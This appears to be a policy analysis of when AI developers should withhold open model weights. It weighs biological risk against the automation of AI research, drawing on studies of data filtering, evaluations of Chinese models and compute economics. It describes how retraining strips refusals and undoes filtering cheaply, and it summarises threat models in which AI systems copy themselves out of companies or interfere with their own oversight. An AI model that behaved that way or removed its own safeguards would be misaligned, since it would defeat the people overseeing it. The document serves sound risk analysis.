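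Poor verification uses up time the model has saved, because people have to check for inflated results like those Claude Fable 5 reported in Epoch AI's test. In the coding example, ten extra hours of checking would increase the time from 64 hours to 74 and cut the speed-up from 1.6 to 1.35.

Anthropic has also started to give some of the checking to Claude, which now reviews every proposed change to the company's code. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The people who wrote the code had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through.

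### Why daily use tells developers little about biology

People who use a model for AI research can see whether it helped. This is harder to observe in biology, where the user who matters most is a would-be attacker with every reason to hide his purpose and results.

The absence of attacks is not very informative either. Anthropic noted in February that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and that an attack might come without early warning signs. If someone made a serious attempt once every ten years on average, and AI tripled that rate, the chance of a year with no attempts would be about 74%, compared with 90% if AI had made no difference. Even several years without an attempt would be weak evidence that AI had not raised the rate.

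METR could treat the lack of reports about Opus 4.6 as evidence because a model that automated a field of science would attract attention, and many people would want to announce it. There would be no such reports if a model had brought a novice halfway to a weapon.

Anthropic sees the biology questions people ask its closed models, but students and legitimate researchers ask many of the same questions. Even if someone gets past the classifiers, the company does not learn whether the answer worked in a laboratory. By February 2026 it had given less priority to reviewing traffic after the fact because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

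In biology, the closest equivalent to Anthropic's own researchers is legitimate biologists. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its biological classifiers, including one life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. But their experience shows only what a model does for trained people, who are closer to the upper biological tier than to the novices in the lower one. When Anthropic asked about biotechnology for its August report, it was told that language models were not yet speeding up development much because physical work remained the bottleneck. An attacker would also have to do some of that work, but would not face delays such as clinical trials.

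In biology, developers still have to rely on tests and trials, however many people use their models. Nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk the model posed. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and it could test the model only on stand-ins for the dangerous work.

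## Experiments on models with published weights

A developer can test a closed model in the form its customers will use, but before publishing weights, it has to ask what the model could do after someone else retrains it. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the model first. OpenAI did this in August 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it published a few weeks after it began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

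### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI further trained copies of the larger of the two models. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained a copy to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. They also trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

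OpenAI compared the biology version of gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The biology version answered written questions about biology very well but fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

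Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology with open models. If anything, their comparison overstates the increase, because they gave gpt-oss extra training that they didn't give the other open models.

But o3 was only slightly weaker than ChatGPT agent, so a modified gpt-oss at about o3's level was close to the point where OpenAI had just begun taking precautions. Wallace and colleagues applied OpenAI's worry about accumulating small gains to open releases, and warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

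OpenAI's framework also covers AI research, under the name self-improvement, but the company did not run a worst-case test of gpt-oss in that area. Wallace and colleagues said this was because the model was not close to High and a little extra training was unlikely to improve the relevant skills by much.

The hacking results support the second reason. Training for hacking barely raised the scores, and in simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless it got hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These weaknesses have little to do with security and would also hold back an automated researcher. The gains in biology came mostly from ending refusals and from better use of a web browser. Refusals had hidden part of the model's ability in biology, but it had never refused the hacking tests.

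A developer can therefore learn more about a model's research ability than about its ability in biology by testing it unmodified. Still, OpenAI's case for skipping the test relied on gpt-oss being far below the threshold, so it would be a weak case for skipping the test on an open model as strong as the closed models of late 2026.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

Since retraining removes refusals so easily, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the data for some models and, for others, removed documents containing terms associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of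 training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not undo the effect of filtering. Many people retrain open models for harmless purposes, so they could remove an added safeguard by accident.

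Filtering did not protect against information supplied in the prompt. When given the abstract of a relevant biology paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well, because they could still read and reason about facts they had not learned. A safeguard added after training could block this, but no combination of safeguards held when a model was both retrained and given the relevant text.

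O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is a fair answer when the passage is a single abstract, but a weaker one when an agent searches the literature and combines dozens of papers. In SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT agent's main advantage over o3 was on questions where looking things up helped, and filtering the training data would probably preserve much of that advantage.

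### How long the filtering lasts

O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps of retraining can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They thought the harder part might be getting the data, since the harmless stand-in dataset they used and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to make.

Later work confirms that computing cost is no obstacle to undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable data could do it for less than $100. Their own experiment used models that process protein sequences instead of text, which developers usually publish openly. They trained these models with and without viral proteins in the data, at sizes from 8 million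 to 3 billion parameters.

At first the filter worked as intended. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, retraining on the missing viral families restored almost all the lost performance, and the computing for this cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

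In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous biology. They found that filtering medical content out of the training data became more effective as models grew, up to the largest they trained, which had 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation. When they removed individual medical words and passages instead, it was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

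A model can perform very poorly on a subject and still learn it quickly. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about a billion parameters matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after retraining on only 0.1 million tokens, a three-thousandth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Actively suppressing medical knowledge during training raised this to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the original training text. However, the two studies used different measures, and a model can probably learn to predict the wording of medical papers well before it can answer hard questions about them.

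Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested the published *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model's advantage in resisting retraining could disappear or reverse. This finding rests on a few short runs, so it doesn't prove that filtering never helps, but it means that developers cannot use what they left out of the training data to predict how long a model will resist retraining.

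Filtering still hinders people without suitable data or machine learning skills, including many of the novices in the lower biological tier. It would hardly slow a state programme. It might not stop novices for long either, because one skilled person can retrain the model and publish the result. Wallace and colleagues note that people had already shared "uncensored" versions of many open models.

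### Whether either ability can be separated from general skill

Filtering relies on only a small share of the documents containing the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it works for scientific facts and fails for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

Hazardous biology is harder to separate from a model's other knowledge than this suggests. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The halving had no substantial effect on the biology scores.

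Halving the hazardous text in the training data may not be enough. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering when only half of the training data was labeled by subject, so the filter missed much of what it should have removed. The resulting model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model that was 85% of the way through training. A filter apparently has to catch nearly all the unwanted text, which means also removing a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* has 98% recall but only 44% precision, so it catches nearly all the hazardous documents, though more than half of what it flags is harmless.

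Removing hazardous knowledge from a model after training also tends to damage its knowledge of harmless science. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the vocabulary and reasoning that the two share.

AI research ability looks even harder to separate from a model's other abilities, though no one seems to have published an experiment that tests this. The nearest evidence also comes from Roland and colleagues, who trained models in which separate modules held most of the knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off any module left general ability almost unchanged. A model can therefore lose one rare programming language and still program. But AI researchers mostly use common languages, and Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate abilities that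 overlap heavily.

If a developer removed every paper on machine learning from the training data, the model would know fewer techniques, but the *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that it would make good use of the papers if a user put them in the prompt. It could also still fix bugs, speed up slow code and analyse experiments, which make up much of what the companies' research tests measure. Removing those skills would mean removing programming and statistics, and few people would want a model without them.

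A narrower target might be knowledge of how to run very large training jobs. But leading companies keep much of that knowledge secret, so a model trained on public text has probably learned little of it.

Dangerous biological capability is easier to remove from a model than skill at AI research, most clearly at the lower biological tier, where a novice needs particular facts about known agents. To reach the upper tier, a model would need to reason well about proteins, experiments and unexpected results. Drug researchers want the same abilities, and a developer would probably find them almost as hard to remove as skill at AI research.

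### What evaluators have measured in Chinese open models

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. One of the most detailed official evaluations is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open model at the time. The table compares GLM-5.2 with two closed American models.

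| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (CAISI's private test) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Fixing reported bugs in public software | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

GLM-5.2 scored close to the closed models on public science tests but far below them on CAISI's private programming test, whose questions it could not have seen in training. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

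CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 on AI research tasks, so its programming scores are the best available substitute. On these, GLM-5.2, the best open model of June 2026, scored below Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 to be below even its old, lower threshold for AI research.

CAISI measured how willing models were to answer sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test provides little evidence about uplift.

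In July, the Chinese company Moonshot followed with a larger model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Z.ai's experience with CAISI is a reason to discount such comparisons until someone else repeats them.

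The leading Chinese models of 2026 appear to have no independent scores for dangerous biological ability or AI research ability, so any estimate of how close they are to either threshold has to rely on their general ability.

### How far open models are behind closed ones

Several groups estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the level of the best open model. Epoch AI and CAISI each combine many benchmarks into an overall score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked hacking ability since 2023, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the institute's recent estimate. The newest figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*,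 which ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open models at hacking.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | 3 months |
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | Up to 10 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
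| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Semafor, citing UK AISI, August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In 2026, open models seem to trail closed models by about four to eight months. The results for GLM-5.2 suggest that part of this range comes from the choice of tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores, so the true gap may be closer to eight months. These estimates also count from a closed model's public release, although its developer may have been using it internally for some time before then.

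### When open models reached the level of the first biological precautions

Anthropic applied its biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July. Adding the shortest lag in the table to May 2025 gives August 2025, and adding the longest to July 2025 gives May 2026.

Evaluations of particular models narrow that range. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was still weaker than Opus 4 at agentic hacking and software tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best closed models. That puts it level with those of August 2025, a month after ChatGPT agent. Between late 2025 and April 2026, then, open models probably passed the level of overall ability at which developers first took biological precautions.

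They may have done so sooner in biology, since the modified gpt-oss was already about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests in August 2025. But a model trained mainly for programming might be weaker in biology than its overall score implied.

The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from closed models of that generation, even without classifiers. The open models that reached the same level are probably no more dangerous than those closed models.

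Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged it to be below its threshold for AI research. If open models continue to lag by four to eight months, one as capable as Mythos 5.2 would appear roughly between March and July 2027.

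## The argument that research automation leads to every other hazard

If open models keep trailing closed ones by a few months, someone will sooner or later publish the weights of a model that can do most AI research. By one line of argument, no release would be more serious, because people could use that model to build others with whatever dangerous abilities it lacks. The argument runs as follows:

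1. A model that automates AI research lets whoever holds it build stronger models.
2. Stronger models bring biological hazards, hacking hazards and control hazards. (A control hazard is an AI system that pursues aims of its own and that people cannot stop.)
3. Publishing a model's weights puts the model in anyone's hands for good.
4. So publishing a model that automates AI research releases, in time, the hazards of the models that people build with it.

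### Where the premises come from

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. It reports on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. The paper warns about stolen models rather than published ones. Thieves could use a stolen model to build more powerful systems without first assembling a talented research staff. A model might also copy itself out of a company and keep improving, becoming extremely dangerous only months or years later. Publishing a model's weights would have much the same effect as having them stolen.

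The workshop produced two thresholds. AI agents reach the first when a company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. They reach the second when they can improve within about a year to the point where they could, for example, kill tens of millions of people. They must be able to improve this much with little compute and with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Only the second threshold is strong enough to support premise 1, and Clymer and colleagues say it "may never be crossed".

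Their definition of "little compute" is oddly generous, allowing anything less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. They may have meant a hundredth of that training compute. Taken literally, the definition would let a model cross the threshold even if only someone with an enormous number of chips could use it.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on another workshop, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025. It describes two ways automated research could raise the risks from AI. People would understand and control the research less, and they would have less time to notice new dangers, including easier cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both concerns are mainly about what happens inside AI companies, so they support premise 2 more than they support the conclusion about publishing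 weights.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report states premise 2 in its broadest form, saying that automating AI research might speed up progress so much that it "puts a very broad set of risks on the table". The company's best guess was that automated research, in AI and other key fields, was the threat most likely to transform the world. But it also thought it unclear whether faster AI development increases or reduces overall risk. It listed as one of the possible benefits that democracies might keep their lead over authoritarian states, which is a reason to develop AI faster but not to publish model weights.

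Few people would dispute premise 3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that versions of an open model become hard to trace as they spread. This matters because the danger lies in what people build later. Participants in the 2025 workshop wanted developers to tell their governments quickly about dangerous abilities that emerge from automated research. A government can ask this of a few large companies, but it has no list of everyone who downloaded an open model.

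### What AI researchers think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants described it as a risk that amplifies the others, which the study calls a "meta risk". One participant said that it "just speeds up other threat models."

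Most participants accepted something like premise 2, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. They disagreed more about how far the process could go. Participants in 16 interviews expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, and in 11 of those interviews compute came up as a possible limit. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

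The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some of whom they found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten of the final 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They also defined automated research broadly, to include any system that contributes meaningfully to building frontier models, so a participant could call it a severe risk without believing that a few people with a downloaded model could do much with it.

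Of the twenty participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would offer such models to the public, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected public deployment. Those who expected internal use usually cited competitive advantage and the need to use scarce chips for purposes other than serving customers. If they are right, a leading company is unlikely to publish a research-automating model, whatever its safety policy requires. The decision whether to publish one will then fall mostly to developers slightly behind the frontier who hope to gain from openness.

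### Labour without compute

The main objection to premise 1 is that downloading model weights doesn't provide the chips researchers need to test ideas and train the resulting models. A small group has few chips, no matter how many automated researchers it can use.

For example, suppose a leading company's research labour, compute and pace of progress are all set to 1. A small group has 0.01 of the labour and 0.001 of the compute. An open model then raises the group's research labour to 10, ten times the company's.

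If labour can substitute fairly freely for compute, the pace of research might be the square root of their product. The group's pace then rises from √(0.01 × 0.001), or about 0.003, to √(10 × 0.001) = 0.1. That is about 32 times its earlier pace and a tenth of the company's.

If each input limits the other, the harmonic mean is a better formula because it stays close to the smaller of two numbers. A thousandfold increase in labour then makes the group 10% faster, raising its speed from 2 ÷ (100 + 1,000), or 0.0018, to 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1,000), or 0.0020.

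Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another. It is 1 for the square root and 0.5 for the harmonic mean. At 0, extra labour adds nothing without extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from staff to chips. The estimate was 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other very easily.

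Then they changed one assumption. Because larger models need larger experiments, they measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. By that measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to about 0.

The table applies the whole range to the small group, giving labour and compute equal weight.

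| Elasticity of substitution | Group's pace before | Group's pace with the open model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 0.005 | 3.2 | About 700 times as fast |
| 1 (square root) | 0.003 | 0.1 | 32 times as fast |
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 0.0018 | 0.0020 | 10% faster |
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu, large experiments) | 0.001 | 0.001 | None |

In the top row, a group with a thousandth of the company's chips makes progress three times as fast as the company did without the model. That is hard to believe, which suggests that an elasticity estimated from ordinary changes in company budgets does not hold for a thousandfold jump in labour.

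### Which case is nearer the truth

The two estimates rest on only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. An error in that fraction would not matter if the fraction stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed much over the decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a review that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

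The review gives several reasons to think compute matters a great deal. By one estimate it cites, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and most of the rest went on experiments. If careful thought could easily replace experiments, a company would presumably run fewer of them. Another study it cites found that better pretraining methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Over three years, those rates compound to factors of about 16 and 3.4. Some of the best ideas therefore help only people who can afford very large training runs.

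Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were building large models, which would weaken that last point. A small group with many automated researchers could look for methods that suit small models, and nobody knows how many of those are left to find.

The example also overstates the small group's labour at 10 units, because automated researchers need chips too. Suppose the company could run automated staff equal to a hundred times its human staff if it used all its chips. The group, with a thousandth of the chips, could then add only 0.1 units to its labour. Under the square-root formula, its progress would speed up by a factor of 3.3 rather than 32, and it would have no chips left for experiments. Running these systems already takes a noticeable amount of compute at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal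 coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, this requires both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per chip to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He expresses each improvement as a return that must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for research per chip, both with wide margins of error, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

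Tadepalli counts only the chips that run automated researchers, not those needed for experiments and for training new models. So a runaway is about as likely as not even with most of the compute objection set aside. But his model also gives the other side some support, because the number of chips does not appear in either condition. A small group could therefore in principle start the same process as a large company, though much more slowly.

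Cunningham and colleagues make a rougher estimate for the leading companies. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if researchers' output quadrupled over that period, which is very likely an overestimate according to the review, each point raised output by only 9%. The effect has been getting stronger, so the estimate does not rule out self-sustaining progress soon.

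The square root may fairly describe progress at a company that makes its researchers a few times faster, and Cotra's calculation about Anthropic relied on the same assumption. For a group with a thousandth of the usual compute, progress is probably much closer to the harmonic mean. Anthropic expects something similar in its most extreme scenario, in which AI systems build their own successors and the pace depends entirely on how much compute they have and how quickly they find ways to use less of it.

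### Gains that need few chips

A group that downloads a model can skip training one from scratch and put all its effort into post-training, the further training that shapes a finished model for particular uses. Post-training usually costs far less than training from scratch. Much of the work is preparing examples and practice tasks, which AI can help with. An employee of a frontier company told Toner and colleagues that he had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built alone.

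This reply is somewhat persuasive for biology, where retraining brought out ability that gpt-oss's refusals had hidden, but extra training barely improved the same model's hacking. Post-training on a small budget seems better suited to specialising a model once than to producing the series of ever stronger models that premise 1 requires. But a single specialised model might be enough for someone who wants a weapon.

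The group might also rent chips or steal access to them, though large purchases of computing are more visible than a download. In the example, ten times as much compute would make the group ten times as fast under the harmonic mean, where compute is the only constraint, and about three times as fast under the square root. Clymer and colleagues mention that escaped AI agents might acquire resources for themselves, but give no estimate of the amount.

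### Who would gain most

A different objection concerns well-funded developers, which already have their own models. A leading company would learn little from a rival's published weights, and a developer slightly behind it with plenty of chips would save some months. The first open model able to automate research would also matter far more than the second.

The objection leaves out anyone who has chips but few good researchers. A state programme might have 0.3 of the leading company's compute and, like the small group, only 0.01 of its labour. An open model would again raise the programme's labour to 10. Its pace would rise from 0.05 to 1.7 under the square root, or from 0.02 to 0.58 under the harmonic mean. Either way, it would progress at least 30 times as fast, because its main constraint was labour.

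The compute objection therefore applies to small groups but hardly at all to such a state, and some companies may be in the same position. This is close to the worry behind the safeguards in Claude Fable 5, and it is the best argument for premise 1. It assumes that at least one such state or company cannot already get a comparable model by other means, including theft.

### Whether stronger models bring every hazard

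Premise 2 assumes that models that improve at AI research will improve at other tasks too. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop found it self-evident that a model good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought such a model would need costly data from each new field.

Toner and colleagues trace the dispute to two questions. One is how much data a model needs to learn an unfamiliar task. The other is whether a field's problems can be solved by thought and simulation, or require a long series of real experiments in which each result guides the next. Problems in biology often require such experiments.

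Cunningham and colleagues also allow that narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, could accelerate without the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. They think this is the likelier course in the near term, and expect the fastest progress in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics.

On that view, hacking hazards would grow first, since a computer can check whether an attack works. Control hazards might grow almost as quickly, because a model with knowledge of how companies build and test AI systems is better placed to interfere with them. Models would improve less at helping with known biological agents, since the laboratory trial with 153 novices suggests that much of the novices' difficulty lay in practical work or in getting usable answers out of the models. Anthropic is more optimistic and expects models that can automate AI research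 to bring their skills to the rest of science. But it also points out that more intelligence cannot speed up some things, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use.

Publishing the weights would reduce at least one hazard. In six of the interviews, researchers worried that the first company or country to automate AI research would pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up, which would be less likely if others with enough chips could use the same weights. Clymer and colleagues also accept that spreading powerful models might strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power, though they would still be cautious about models that can quickly improve to catastrophic levels. The conclusion that releasing one hazard releases all the rest is therefore too strong.

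### Hazards that arrive by a shorter route

The argument is also weaker if some biological harm needs no further AI progress, as may be the case, because that harm could come before research automation. The modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 in biology but was still far from High in AI research. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models of the time scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology.

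An Anthropic trial from the same year supports the same conclusion. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They scored 25% on average with the internet alone and 63% with a version of Claude Opus 4 that had no safeguards, about 2.5 times as much. That was slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic would have counted as reaching its threshold, and every participant with the model still made critical errors. A written plan is also much easier to produce than a virus. But whatever danger there was came directly from the existing model, without anyone having to build a better one first.

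Hacking took a shorter route as well. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks while it was still below High in AI research.

The argument works better for hazards that today's models do not pose, such as help with novel pathogens that would otherwise require a rare expert. Those hazards may well require stronger models. Automated research is one way to get them, but a developer could also train a model on more biological data or wait for ordinary progress.

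### Time to respond

If automated research takes years to lead to weapons or cyberattacks, governments and companies have time to react. Toner and colleagues expect such a delay if models need new data or real experiments in each field, and they note that it could allow time for new policies.

The length of the delay depends on who has the model. A small group working at a tenth of the leading company's original pace would need ten years to make the progress that the company made in one. At 0.2% of that pace, it would need 500 years. The state in the example would need between 7 and 21 months. These figures are based on a constant pace, so they would be smaller if each advance sped up the next. They also leave out what defenders could do with the same model, or with the better ones that leading companies would have by then.

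A delay helps only the people who use it to prepare. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, which is longer than the state would need. The developer cannot withdraw published weights, which leaves slower and more expensive responses, such as restricting the supply of chips or preparing hospitals and computer networks for attacks.

### "Leads to" and "is more urgent than"

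People who argue that research automation leads to other hazards sometimes shift to claiming that it is the most urgent hazard. The interviews cannot separate these two claims, because the view that 20 of 25 researchers endorsed combines severity with urgency. Participants in the Georgetown workshop separated them to some extent. They broadly agreed that runaway progress is possible and that preparation should begin now, but they differed widely on how runaway progress ranked among the risks from AI.

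Urgency depends on how soon the harm could come and what people could still do about it later. A model that gives excellent help with a known pathogen but is poor at AI research would not lead to stronger models, yet it could contribute to an attack within months of its release. A model with the opposite strengths might eventually lead to far worse harm, but only if someone with enough chips spent a year or more building on it, and others would have that time to notice and respond.

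With a closed model, a developer could reasonably deal with the first danger now and keep watching for the second. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the developer has to consider even harms that are years away before releasing them.

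## Which threshold should decide whether weights are published

Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to settle in advance which finding about a model would stop it from publishing. People have proposed, or in practice followed, five rules:

- Biology binds: the weights stay private once the model reaches the biological threshold.
- Research automation binds: the weights stay private once the model reaches the research-automation threshold.
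- Whichever threshold the model reaches first binds.
- No fixed threshold binds, and the developer considers only marginal risk.
- Nothing binds, because openness helps defenders and spreads power.

Few people hold only one of these views. OpenAI, for example, tested gpt-oss for biology and hacking capabilities before publishing it, and also considered the marginal risk of releasing it. A year later, it signed a letter against restricting open weights.

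### The case for biology

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for special caution about biology because biological agents copy themselves and favour the attacker. It also argues that a model's biological ability is harder to observe and measure than its hacking ability, so warning signs will be less clear.

In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, attackers would have an advantage even when defenders have the same model.

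OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss comes closest to this rule in practice, though it also covered hacking. According to *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's safety page for the release, an internal advisory group reviewed the two retrained versions and concluded that neither had reached the High threshold. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, publishing an existing model's weights can require a new review, and testers should retrain a model if its weights will be public.

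This rule relies on weak evidence for its lower tier. Companies have mostly applied the biological label because they could not rule the danger out, and the trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from models of mid-2025. Counting such labels would have kept most leading models closed since then, perhaps to prevent help that novices could not use. A developer might still accept that restriction, since it could publish the weights later if the danger turned out to be small.

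### The case for research automation

Writing soon after Anthropic applied its safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Greenblatt (2025) argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that the lower biological tier is the wrong threshold for withholding weights. He holds this view even though he estimates that open models at that tier would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if such models stayed closed and well guarded.

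Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a pandemic. Covid-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching his total requires a higher chance or a few much worse pandemics. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of openness are that large.

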